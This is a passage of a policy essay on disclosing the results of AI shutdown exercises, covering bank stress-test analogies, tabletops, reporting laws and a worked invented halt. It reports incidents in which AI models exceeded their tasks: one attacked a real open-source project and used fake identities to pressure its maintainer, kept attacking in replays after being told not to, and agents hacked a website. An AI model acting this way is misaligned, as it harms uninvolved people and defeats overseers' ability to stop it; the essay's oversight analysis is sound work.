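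In *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, Goldstein and Sapra (2013) support disclosure but describe its possible drawbacks. Investors who can see which banks are weak will charge them more to borrow, which discourages reckless lending. Publication also lets outsiders ask whether the test was hard enough and what the regulator did about the banks that failed. Exercises would benefit from the same scrutiny. NERC marked its own GridEx objectives "Achieved", and publishing the underlying results would let others check that judgement.

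Not all the costs of publishing a bank's results carry over to other companies. The most serious is a bank run. Depositors who see a bad result and expect others to withdraw their money will hurry to withdraw theirs, and a bank that would otherwise have survived may fail. A utility can't fail that way, since its customers mostly have nowhere else to go. Attackers might converge on a company that did badly, but the company would have time to prepare and the police would know where to look.

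Goldstein and Sapra also fear that banks will learn to pass the test. A manager might choose loans that do well in the official scenario and badly in others, and banks might copy the regulator's model and so all miss the same risks. Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise against giving banks the full model. Cyber exercises have the same problem. A utility that expected a public grade could rehearse last year's GridEx scenario until its staff responded quickly, and neglect everything the scenario left out. Changing the scenario each time helps, but as FEMA's experience showed, it also makes it harder to check whether old weaknesses have been fixed.

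Two other drawbacks of publishing results are particular to finance. Banks insure one another against bad luck, and a bank known to be weak may find no partner. Regulators also learn from share prices, which may become less informative if traders rely on official results and stop doing their own research. Neither drawback has an obvious equivalent in a cyber exercise, although insurers would like to know which utilities responded slowly.

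For these reasons, Goldstein and Sapra prefer publishing results for the banking system as a whole when the aim is to keep the system stable. In June 2020, when the Federal Reserve planned to limit what it published about the pandemic's effect on individual banks, Schoenholtz and Cecchetti argued in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that disclosure is the main point of a stress test and that withholding results would make the tests less credible. The disagreement is partly about what the public needs. Totals are enough for someone deciding whether to trust the whole system, but people choosing where to put their money need results for named institutions, as does a mayor who wants to know whether the local utility can cope.

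Goldstein and Sapra recommend that a regulator publishing bad news about a named bank also publish credible corrective actions. They also recommend making the results as precise as possible, because people overreact to a noisy number. An exercise organiser could adopt both rules. An entry for the control room would give the 40 minutes and the 15-minute target, the date on which the utility named two deputies, and the time its staff took in a second drill.

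## What is published so far about AI shutdown drills, tests and incidents?

No government, AI developer or research body seems to have published the results of an operational AI halt exercise, in which staff switch off a model or run a service without one. Officials and executives have talked through AI emergencies in several tabletop exercises since 2024, and some of the organisers have published lessons from them. A company may have practised a shutdown privately, and no law obliges it to tell anyone.

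The public has learned more from real stoppages. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, shut down one of its own tests after a model attacked a real software project. AISI published how long the shutdown took, whereas the GridEx and Cyber Storm reports don't give the duration of any response.

### Tabletops on AI emergencies

In June 2024 CISA brought Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia and other companies together in Reston, Virginia, to respond to a simulated attack involving AI. CISA did not disclose what the incident was, and Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) called this standard practice for a tabletop. But organizers can disclose more, as NERC does when it describes GridEx's executive tabletops in some detail. In January 2025 CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI incidents,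 which drew on this exercise and another one but did not describe the events that prompted its advice.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) gives a more informative account. The research institute RAND Europe ran three sessions with AISI and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played Cabinet members whose government had publicly backed a fictional model called FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. Halfway through, a rival model appeared with the same abilities and few safeguards. Its developer had released the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download.

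The rival matters to anyone planning a halt because ministers can press a company to cut off a model that runs on its own machines, but nobody can recall copies from other people's computers. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also depended on whatever the developer chose to share. These findings resemble CISA's on Cyber Storm. They are useful and specific about the kind of problem, but they pool the three countries, so a German legislator can't tell which problems arose in the German session.

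Other tabletop exercises have dealt with how governments react to a loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its operators' direction. The Institute for Security and Technology ran a simulation in Washington, described in *Responding to the Unknown*, that gave players ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control. RAND runs a series called Day After AGI, in which players act as a committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a sudden advance in AI. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held a full-day exercise with Canada's Privy Council Office in spring 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* presents the findings as preliminary and invites others to build on them.

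None of these exercises seems to have tested a shutdown. Someone playing a minister can order a shutdown and the discussion moves on, so nobody learns whether the developer could have found every running copy or what else would have stopped working. GridEx's executive tabletop has the same limitation.

AI companies run exercises too, but privately. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", which sounds like a tabletop exercise. Anthropic declined to comment. Curi reports that executives at both companies have been preparing for the political reaction to a catastrophe, and that their planning focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Curi also reports some industry support for a bill requiring a "kill switch" on advanced AI, although experts doubt that anyone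 could turn off all AI systems.

### Real stoppages in 2026

AISI's stoppage is the best documented. The institute had given several models a simulated network to break into, with internet access on and the developers' filters against cyber misuse off. On the morning of 28 July, its security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network. They found that a model had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, according to its *Incident Report*.

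That hour is the kind of figure an outside assessor wants, although AISI gave no target response time to compare it with. It leaves out the longest delay, which came before anyone noticed the problem. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, so the model may have been acting against real people for about three days by then. AISI said it had relied on general security monitoring, not on a system that watched the test as it ran. The models were also easy to stop because they were running on AISI's own machines and no customer depended on them.

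OpenAI also shut down a model in July, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, over several days. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the main model involved and cut off its researchers' access. The halt was so thorough that when METR, an outside research group, came to investigate, its staff could not question the model.

In the largest stoppage, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Some customers must have had to manage without them for 19 days. No public account seems to exist of how quickly Anthropic cut off access and how its customers coped. Such an account would be the closest thing yet to the results of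 a full-scale AI halt exercise.

### What AISI and Anthropic released

AISI published its first report on 4 August, a week after the alert, whereas CISA takes about five months to produce a Cyber Storm report. Readers can also use AISI's figures to work out how often each model misbehaved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Number of such actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
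| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. These rates come from one challenge under unusually permissive conditions, and AISI says it can't tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

AISI also admitted its own mistakes. It had not reconsidered quickly enough whether more capable models should have internet access. In some runs, a badly configured prompt made the challenge appear unsolvable within the model's instructions. AISI added that this didn't fully explain the behaviour, because the model sometimes acted the same way when it had everything it needed.

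On 23 October, AISI (2026) followed up with an investigation of why the model had behaved this way. The full account, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes replaying the incident with simulated tools so that the model could do no harm. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that the model used to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information showing that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 30%.

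This result bears on halts. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that limits on a task would usually come from the operator's or user's instructions, not from such a summary. A model might obey those instructions more reliably, but anyone who plans to stop a model by telling it to stop should test whether that works. In July AISI relied on terminating the runs.

The investigation names the models it compares, including competitors' models, and reports that six of the seven tested often attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people. No organiser of a large voluntary cyber exercise has published named failures like this. AISI can do so partly because it runs the products it grades and does not depend on the maker's staff to admit mistakes. But it needs developers to give it early access and switch off their filters, so a developer that disliked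 the results could become less helpful.

Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), on the same day. Anthropic agrees with AISI that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations. The two documents are not fully independent, because Anthropic and AISI worked from the same transcripts and discussed their findings with each other.

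They also agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could analyse the complete transcripts, and that a larger group could read versions without the sensitive information. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. The public gets the analysis and some excerpts, with placeholders for names and technical details. Readers therefore can't check how any particular run was classified, but METR, which isn't responsible for the test or the model, should be able to.

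AISI told GitHub, which hosts the project, before publishing the August report, and worked with it to remove what the model had left behind. AISI also announced changes to its own procedures, and by October it no longer allowed internet access by default in its cyber tests. The reports give an attacker little that would help against AISI or the maintainer, because the weakness was in a test setup that AISI could change quickly. A utility that had to wait for a new transformer to fix a weakness could not be as open about it.

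In a post published before AISI's report, Anthropic described four incidents in which its models had reached the open internet during security tests. A contractor had set up the tests wrongly, and the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then scanned its records for more cases in two stages, the second of which covered 9.2 million transcripts, and found no others of similar or greater severity. The number of transcripts helps an outside assessor judge how thorough the search was, but it doesn't show how many cases the scan would miss.

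### The secret US testing framework

The US government has been much less open about how it tests models. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their best models before release. In August the White House went over the finished framework with invited companies but did not plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Other companies, researchers and American allies would not see the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

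Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, requested the records under FOIA on 7 August and then sued (Joe Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government sent 132 pages in mid-September. The AI commentator Gary Marcus, who saw them, wrote that they revealed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework and its legal basis.

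On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, although it had reached an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index that came with the refusal:

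- The framework itself has seven pages. The government withheld it as classified, as covered by another statute and as internal deliberation.
- A draft executive order, also seven pages long, is the record that the government cites for the framework's legal basis. It withheld this as internal deliberation.
- The other 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" that may use a model before its release. The government said it had derived the names from confidential customer lists.

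The case for withholding the partners' names is fairly strong, because a thief who wanted a powerful model before its release could target the partner with the weakest security. The case for withholding the entire framework seems weaker. Regulators sometimes keep a test secret so that the people taking it can't prepare too narrowly. That reason doesn't apply here, because the companies being tested already have the rules that are withheld from the public.

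A court may also have to decide whether these records can be classified, since officials sent most of them to private companies and only people with clearances may receive classified information. The government also cites the 2015 Act on sharing cyber threat information. If a court agreed that the Act covers a policy for testing models, agencies could use it to withhold much of what an AI halt exercise produces.

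Some American testing is public. In September 2025, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A government can more easily publish unflattering results about a foreign competitor than about a domestic company whose cooperation it needs, so AISI's reports on Anthropic and OpenAI models are a better example of what a government can publish about a cooperating company.

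### What the incident-reporting laws would reveal

California, New York and the European Union have rules on reporting serious AI incidents. Under all three, officials get the full report and the public gets much less.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 | Who sees the full report | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services, which may share it with other officials | An annual summary without names, starting in 2027 |
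| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Annual reports by that office |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Duties since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No incident reports; summaries of some safety documents |

Under California's SB 53, a developer of the most advanced models has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not apply to these reports. The state's annual summary of them may also contain little detail, because only a handful of companies train models large enough to be covered. If the state received two reports in a year, it could say very little about either without readers guessing which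 company was involved.

New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, and the state amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's. In the European Union, the AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models "without undue delay". The voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It also asks signatories to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where this would help reduce serious risks.

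None of these laws would require a company to report on an AI halt exercise, because an exercise is not an incident. They may not cover the events at AISI either. California's SB 53 defines critical incidents mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm, but it also includes a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe. Mythos 5 deceived the maintainer of a software project, not its developer, during a test run by a government body, and AISI found no resulting harm. SB 53 probably would not have required Anthropic to disclose this.

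SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework that includes how they identify and respond to critical incidents. Developers may remove trade secrets and security details, but must describe the kind of information removed and why. An outside assessor could check the framework for a shutdown procedure, then ask whether anyone has tried it.

The AI Act also lets the Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A real halt in Europe could therefore begin with a Commission order, so both the Commission and the companies have a reason to rehearse a halt.

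### The outside auditors

Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement follows voluntary commitments they signed with President Trump in September. It is unclear whether the public will see any of the auditors' findings.

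Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general withdrew 13 reports written that way, so the AI auditors would be sensible to wait for the standards before reaching conclusions.

Public reporting on AI shutdown procedures may well come to resemble financial auditing. Shareholders receive a short signed opinion on a company's accounts, while the auditor's working papers and most of its advice to managers stay private. A similar opinion on an AI company might confirm that it has a shutdown procedure without disclosing whether anyone has tested it or how long the shutdown took.

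METR's work at OpenAI is a more open precedent. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could remove sensitive information before publication, and METR stated that the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the text noted it. Readers have to take METR's word for that, but they know that someone outside the company saw the missing parts and judged whether they mattered.

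## How should an AI halt exercise report its results?

The organiser of an AI halt exercise should publish how long the halt took, how many operators completed it, which kinds of service failed and what will change as a result. It can withhold the names of operators that did badly, and the technical reasons, for a fixed period. Published proposals for cyber exercises and AI emergencies already contain most of the measures such a report needs. The rules for counting operators that don't respond, the expiry dates for withheld information and the sealed full report are inferred from the exercises in earlier sections or borrowed from other fields, and nobody seems to have tried them on an AI halt.

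Governments may soon have results to report. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to study whether California should require a "kill switch" for the most advanced models, with an independent organisation continually checking that it works (State of California, *Executive Order N-9-26*, 2026). In November the officials recommended that companies develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and that the state gain the power to order an immediate shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The state would use this power when a company refuses to act (Johnson, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, 2026).

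The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require developers to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). None of these proposals is law yet. If one passes, someone will have to test the kill switches and decide who may read the results.

### What to measure

In a FedScoop commentary on cyber exercises, Kathy Hsu asks organisers to record how long decisions took, whether containment worked and how the response affected the service. The Bureau of AI's blog post *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* advises companies to document how staff can disable each AI system, who may do it, how long it takes and what breaks downstream. Together, these items cover most of what an outside assessor would want from a halt exercise.

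The organiser should start by timing the interval from the alarm to the decision to halt. OpenAI's responders pause an AI system's activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an automated alert is false, according to The Next Web (2026). A drill could show whether they meet that limit at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. This interval leaves out any delay between the start of a problem and the alarm, which was about three days in the UK AI Security Institute's July incident. An organiser knows when its simulated fault began, so it can publish that delay too.

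The report should also give the time from the decision to halt to the confirmed stop. Timing only from when the order reaches an operator would leave out the time spent looking for phone numbers. The report also needs to define "stopped." Hsu points out that one team may count an alert as a success while another expects containment. The same confusion is likely in a halt, because an operator might report success after blocking new requests while old jobs kept running. One workable rule is that a copy of a model has stopped when it has no jobs running and doesn't answer a test request.

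A headline under NDTV's *Ai Shutdown* tag summed up the government's June order on Anthropic's models as "90 Minutes To Shutdown". A report on a halt needs to give both the time limit in the order and the time the company took to comply.

The share of systems that stopped depends on the list the organiser started with. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (2026) that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are numerous and hard to see. They imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a model, adapts it and runs it on rented machines that the developer does not control. The developer's list might not include that copy. An organiser should therefore say who compiled the list and how many unlisted copies the exercise found.

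A halt can also cover more than the order requires. The June order barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to two models, and the company disabled them for everyone, according to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026). That may have been the only quick way to comply, but the report should still count the customers who lost access even though the order didn't cover them.

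The organiser should also record which operators it couldn't reach and why. A wrong phone number, an approver without a deputy and a refusal each need a different remedy. This recommendation is an inference from GridEx, where most organisations didn't answer the survey and nobody knows why.

The halt itself does harm, so the report needs to cover the services that failed without AI. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that leaders are more likely to authorise an emergency shutdown if they know the damage will be manageable. An official who has seen hospitals get through a drill by working on paper has better grounds for ordering a real halt than one who is guessing.

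Finally, the report should record the restart, including which office authorised it, what evidence that office had and how many copies were still unaccounted for. Gruetzemacher argues that containment must hold until responders have removed the threat, because relaxing it earlier puts everyone back where they started. In June the authority was clear because Anthropic announced, in a post quoted by Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls and that the company would begin restoring access the next day. When a company halts its own model, the manager who approves the restart may be the one losing revenue, and the report should disclose that.

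Organizers also have to report which halt method they tested. Colgan and colleagues list six methods in order of escalation, and the first two columns of the table follow their list. The figures in the third column are inferences about what an exercise could report for each method.

| Way of stopping | Who acts | Figure an exercise could report |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and monitoring | Developer or the firm using the model | Time from fault to alarm |
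| Cutting network links and revoking passwords, voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Accounts found later that nobody had listed |
| Shutting down the model | Developer | Share of listed copies confirmed stopped |
| Shutting down the site | Data centre operator | Time to reach someone who can approve it |
| Forced disconnection from the network | Network companies, internet exchanges | Connections still open at the deadline |
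| Cutting grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Time the site ran on backup power |

An exercise in which every company cooperates tests the first three or four. California's proposed power is meant for a company that refuses, so an exercise testing that power would have to measure how long it takes to compel someone. The result might be embarrassing, since Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could today cut a runaway system's electricity both quickly and lawfully. They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who decides to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision.

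The organiser should set a pass mark for each measure before the exercise, as Hsu recommends for cyber exercises, and publish it next to the result. NERC marked its GridEx objectives "Achieved" based partly on attendance, which is easy to do when nobody has set a number in advance. An independent evaluator should agree to the marks, because operators who set their own will tend to choose ones they can meet.

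### An invented halt with 40 operators

Suppose a regulator tests a halt of one widely used model. Forty operators, including hospitals, banks and delivery companies, run the model, and a register lists 200 copies on their machines. The operators know the date of the exercise but not the hour. They actually switch the model off and run their services without it until the regulator authorises a restart.

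The alarm comes at 09:00. At 09:24 the regulator's duty director decides to halt, which gives the operators until 11:24. By then 31 have confirmed that all their copies have stopped. Another six confirm later, the last at 14:10. Three never answer. At 15:30 the duty director authorises the restart.

| Measure | Pass mark | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm to decision | 30 minutes | 24 minutes | Yes |
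| Operators confirming within two hours | 32 of 40 (80%) | 31 of 40 (78%) | No |
| Operators reached by end of play | 40 of 40 | 37 of 40 | No |
| Listed copies confirmed stopped by end of play | 190 of 200 (95%) | 182 of 200 (91%) | No |
| Services that protect life | None stops | None among 37 operators; 3 unknown | Unknown |
| Restart | Every listed copy accounted for | 18 copies unaccounted for | No |

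In the second row, the 31 operators that met the two-hour deadline are 78% of all 40, which is a fail, but 84% of the 37 that answered, which would be a pass. An organiser could truthfully print "84% of responding operators halted within two hours" and even add that all of them halted in the end. The report must therefore give the count and the base, and the pass mark must specify the base beforehand. The public version needs only two sentences: "Of 40 operators told to halt, 31 confirmed within two hours, against a pass mark of 32. Six confirmed later and three never answered."

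The report should give percentages out of all 40 operators, including the three that did not report. A utility that ignored the GridEx survey may have defended itself very well, so its response is simply missing data, but an operator's failure to report during a halt is part of the result. The three may have switched everything off and forgotten to report it, but in a real emergency the duty director would have had to assume that their 18 copies were still running.

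Averages raise a similar problem. If three of 40 operators never confirm, the organiser can't calculate a mean time for all 40, and a mean for the other 37 would make the group look faster than it was. The organiser can still report how long it took half of all the operators to confirm (say 50 minutes) and how long it took 90% of them, or 36 operators (say 4 hours and 12 minutes). If more than four never confirm, the organiser should report that the group didn't reach 90%.

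Counting copies gives a less favorable result than counting operators. Suppose the 31 punctual operators ran 138 copies, the six late ones 44 and the silent ones 18. Then only 69% of the copies had stopped within two hours, because the late operators tended to be bigger. The public version should include both figures.

An operator's confirmation that a copy has stopped is only a claim, so the evaluator sends test requests to 20 of the 182 copies reported stopped. One replies, which is 5% of the sample, but with so few checks the share of all 182 that would reply could plausibly be as high as a quarter. The report should keep the figure of 182 and print the failed check beside it, and the evaluator should test more copies next time.

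Missing the mark by one operator doesn't mean much by itself. If every operator had an independent 80% chance of meeting the limit, the number on time would usually fall between 27 and 37 by chance, so a score of 34 the following year wouldn't prove improvement. The nine operators that were late or silent are a better guide to what needs fixing than the "fail" result.

### Who reads which version

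The full report should exist in three versions: one for the public, one for vetted readers and one for the regulator and the evaluator. Vetted readers might be other operators with the same weakness, registered auditors, researchers and legislators' staff. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have used only two versions for audits. The developer would have published a redacted report and kept the complete one, which the state's attorney general could read. The Traffic Light Protocol could mark the versions, but its labels lack the expiry dates that this scheme sets for every restriction.

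| Item | First readers | When the restriction ends |
|---|---|---|
| Counts, times, pass marks, participants, what the exercise left out | Everyone | No restriction |
| Results by sector, for sectors with at least ten operators | Everyone | No restriction |
| Each operator's timeline, under a letter; causes of delay | Vetted readers | After a successful retest, or at 12 months |
| Names of late and silent operators and of services that failed | Regulator and evaluator | After a successful retest, or at 12 months |
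| How operators check that a halt order is genuine | Regulator and evaluator | At five years |

The choice of 12 months is a judgement. It gives most operators time to make repairs, and the calculation in the section on secrecy showed that a known date does more good than an early one, as long as people start work to meet it. An operator that needs longer could ask the regulator for one extension, and the regulator would publish the extension and a reason without naming the operator. If the regulator did nothing, the item would become public. This reverses the American practice for exercise files, where an outsider usually has to know that a record exists and ask for it.

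If the report gives the total and separate figures for hospitals and banks, anyone can subtract to find the combined figures for the remaining operators. The organiser should check that this group also contains at least ten operators.

A discussion-only exercise with an invented scenario hardly needs these versions. For example, *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) is a public after-action report on four runs of a RAND tabletop exercise about a robot insurgency.

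The UK Covid-19 inquiry's deadlines of three months for a report and six for an action plan would suit the public summary and the list of fixes. The headline counts could come out much sooner because they come from clocks and logs. The AI Security Institute, for example, published its first incident report within a week of the alert.

The public list of corrective actions should show whether anyone has checked each fix. Hsu points out that closing a ticket proves somebody did something but not that the defence improved, and FEMA's "closed" actions had the same weakness. The list for the invented exercise might begin like this:

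| Problem | Fix | Owner | Due | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three operators never answered | Each names two deputies with night-time numbers | The three operators | 1 March | Done; unannounced test call to follow |
| A copy answered after its operator had confirmed | Operators send a test request before confirming | All operators | 1 April | Open |
| Restart with 18 copies unaccounted for | Director must see the register before approving | Regulator | 1 February | Done; retested, passed |

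### Choosing the evaluator

Members of Congress who have pressed OpenAI about its July incident have had limited access to information. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to the company's chief executive about reports that it had restricted independent auditing of its agents' behaviour (Blumenthal, 2026). Representative Greg Casar complained that the company had not given members the information they requested, and listed unanswered questions, such as what happened to the passwords and data its models took. The Bureau of AI post points out that a review is external but not independent if the reviewer sees only what the company selects.

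The evaluator of a halt exercise should choose which copies to test, send the test requests, read the logs and be in the room when the decision is made. The public version should state how much of this the evaluator was able to do. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes something comparable for testing AI models, in which an hour of testing with full access to a model would count in full and an hour of only sending it questions would count for a fifth. Mehta offers these weights as placeholders. A halt exercise doesn't need a formula and could report the evaluator's access in one sentence, for instance that the evaluator chose the sample but couldn't read the logs of two operators.

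California may soon have suitable evaluators. The September order gives officials until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent verification organisations and until 1 December 2027 for work on a state registry of AI auditors. The regulator should appoint and pay the evaluator, using a levy on operators if necessary. An evaluator that relied on the developer for its next contract would have a reason to be lenient, and the Department of Homeland Security's "feel good" reports show that even a government inspector can be too lenient.

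*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes California's existing law on advanced AI as a system in which companies disclose what they do and the evidence for it, and government bodies verify the claims. Similarly, in a halt exercise the public would read the claims and the evaluator's verdict on them, and could leave most of the evidence to the regulator, at least for the first year.

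### Sealing the full report

If the full report stays closed for a year, someone could alter it before release. The temptation would be strongest after a real disaster, when people started asking what the exercise had shown. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the report at the start of that year is an easy way to make any change detectable.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. With SHA-256, a common standard, the string is always 64 characters long. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from a hash to the file, or to make a second file with the same hash.

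The organiser would use it in four steps:

1. It finishes the full report and adds a long random string at the end.
2. It calculates the hash of the complete file and prints the 64 characters in the public summary.
3. It gives copies of the file to the regulator and the evaluator, who check that the hash matches.
4. When the restrictions end, it publishes the file, and any reader can calculate the hash and compare it with the one in the summary.

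If the two hashes match, nobody has altered the report since the summary came out. The random string stops outsiders from guessing the report's contents. Without it, an outsider who suspected that the closed file was a short form with one operator's name in it could fill in the form with each of the 40 names, hash each version and see which one matched.

A reader needs the whole file to check a single hash, so an organiser that wants to release the report in parts can give each chapter its own random string and hash, and print all the hashes in the summary. It could then release the chapter on delays after 12 months and keep the chapter on checking halt orders closed for five years, and readers could still check the chapter they had.

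The same method works before the exercise. Organisers can't publish the scenario in advance, but they can publish its hash and the pass marks. When they release the scenario afterwards, readers can check it against the hash to confirm that nobody made it easier halfway through.

Cryptographers have long used hashes to commit people to documents they haven't yet shown. Applying the idea to exercise reports is an inference. A matching hash shows that the report hasn't changed since the summary, but the evaluator still has to make sure the report was true and complete, and a hash can't force anyone to publish it. Somebody also has to keep the exact file, because nobody can rebuild a lost report from its 64-character hash, and re-saving a document can change its hash even if every word stays the same.

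The underlying records need to be preserved too. The House bill would require companies to preserve forensic records of certain incidents, including a model's weights and activity logs, according to the Office of Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*. An organiser could ask for the logs of a halt exercise to be preserved on the same terms, so that an auditor could check the times years later.

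### Trade secrets, rival states and false comfort

Companies will say that the results contain trade secrets. Some results do, such as customer lists and the number of copies each customer runs. But the time a company took to stop its model reveals nothing about how it built the model. Mehta's proposed reporting form for AI risks is meant to let officials act without making laboratories give up trade secrets. It copies a banking rule that standardises what banks disclose but lets them manage risk in their own way. A company should have to claim secrecy item by item, the regulator should decide each claim, and the claim should expire like any other restriction.

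Anonymity is the harder problem, because so few companies develop the most advanced models. If a report said that "a leading developer" took six hours to stop its model, readers could narrow it down to about six companies. Naming the developer and pooling its customers' results, as in the invented exercise, would be simpler. Developers may refuse to volunteer on those terms, in which case only a law could make them report results, as licensing does for nuclear plants.

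Rival states are a better reason for caution. A foreign government could learn from a detailed report which hospitals or banks can't work without AI, and might then try to provoke a halt. It could also attack during one, while staff were busy with paper forms. So the names of failed services should stay restricted until the operators have had a chance to fix them, and the procedure for checking a halt order should stay secret much longer. The totals are far less useful to an enemy. A government that learned that 31 of 40 operators halted on time still wouldn't know which nine didn't, and a country that wants to halt AI jointly with others may need to show them figures like these. AI systems may also read published accounts of how a halt failed, so the causes of a failure should stay restricted until someone has fixed them.

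The strongest objection is that a good score may falsely reassure people. The 40 operators were willing, knew the date, and only had to stop the copies on a list. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a short paper on the tools a government would need, calls shutdown relatively straightforward as long as the systems are confined to data centres. Most exercises will test that case because it is the one organisers can stage. Gruetzemacher separates accidents, which automatic cut-offs can handle, from cases in which an AI system works against the people trying to stop it. A perfect score in an accident drill is weak evidence that operators could stop a system that resists. In replays of the AI Security Institute's July incident, a model sometimes carried on after being told not to attack, which is a reason to take the difference seriously.

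Printing the exercise's limits next to its score would help. The invented summary could follow its two sentences of results with "The exercise did not test unlisted copies, an operator that refuses, or a model that resists." Hsu asks for the same kind of statement in cyber exercises, along with the date and the systems tested.

Scores also go out of date. Hsu warns that a new cloud service or a change in permissions can undo a defence that passed its last test, and Mehta would recalculate a model's risk whenever it gained access to more systems and users. A halt result should also expire after 12 months or when the operators move to a new model, whichever comes first. Some developers release a new model every few months, so the one that passed the drill could be out of use before the three-month summary appeared. The summary should therefore name the version the operators switched off.
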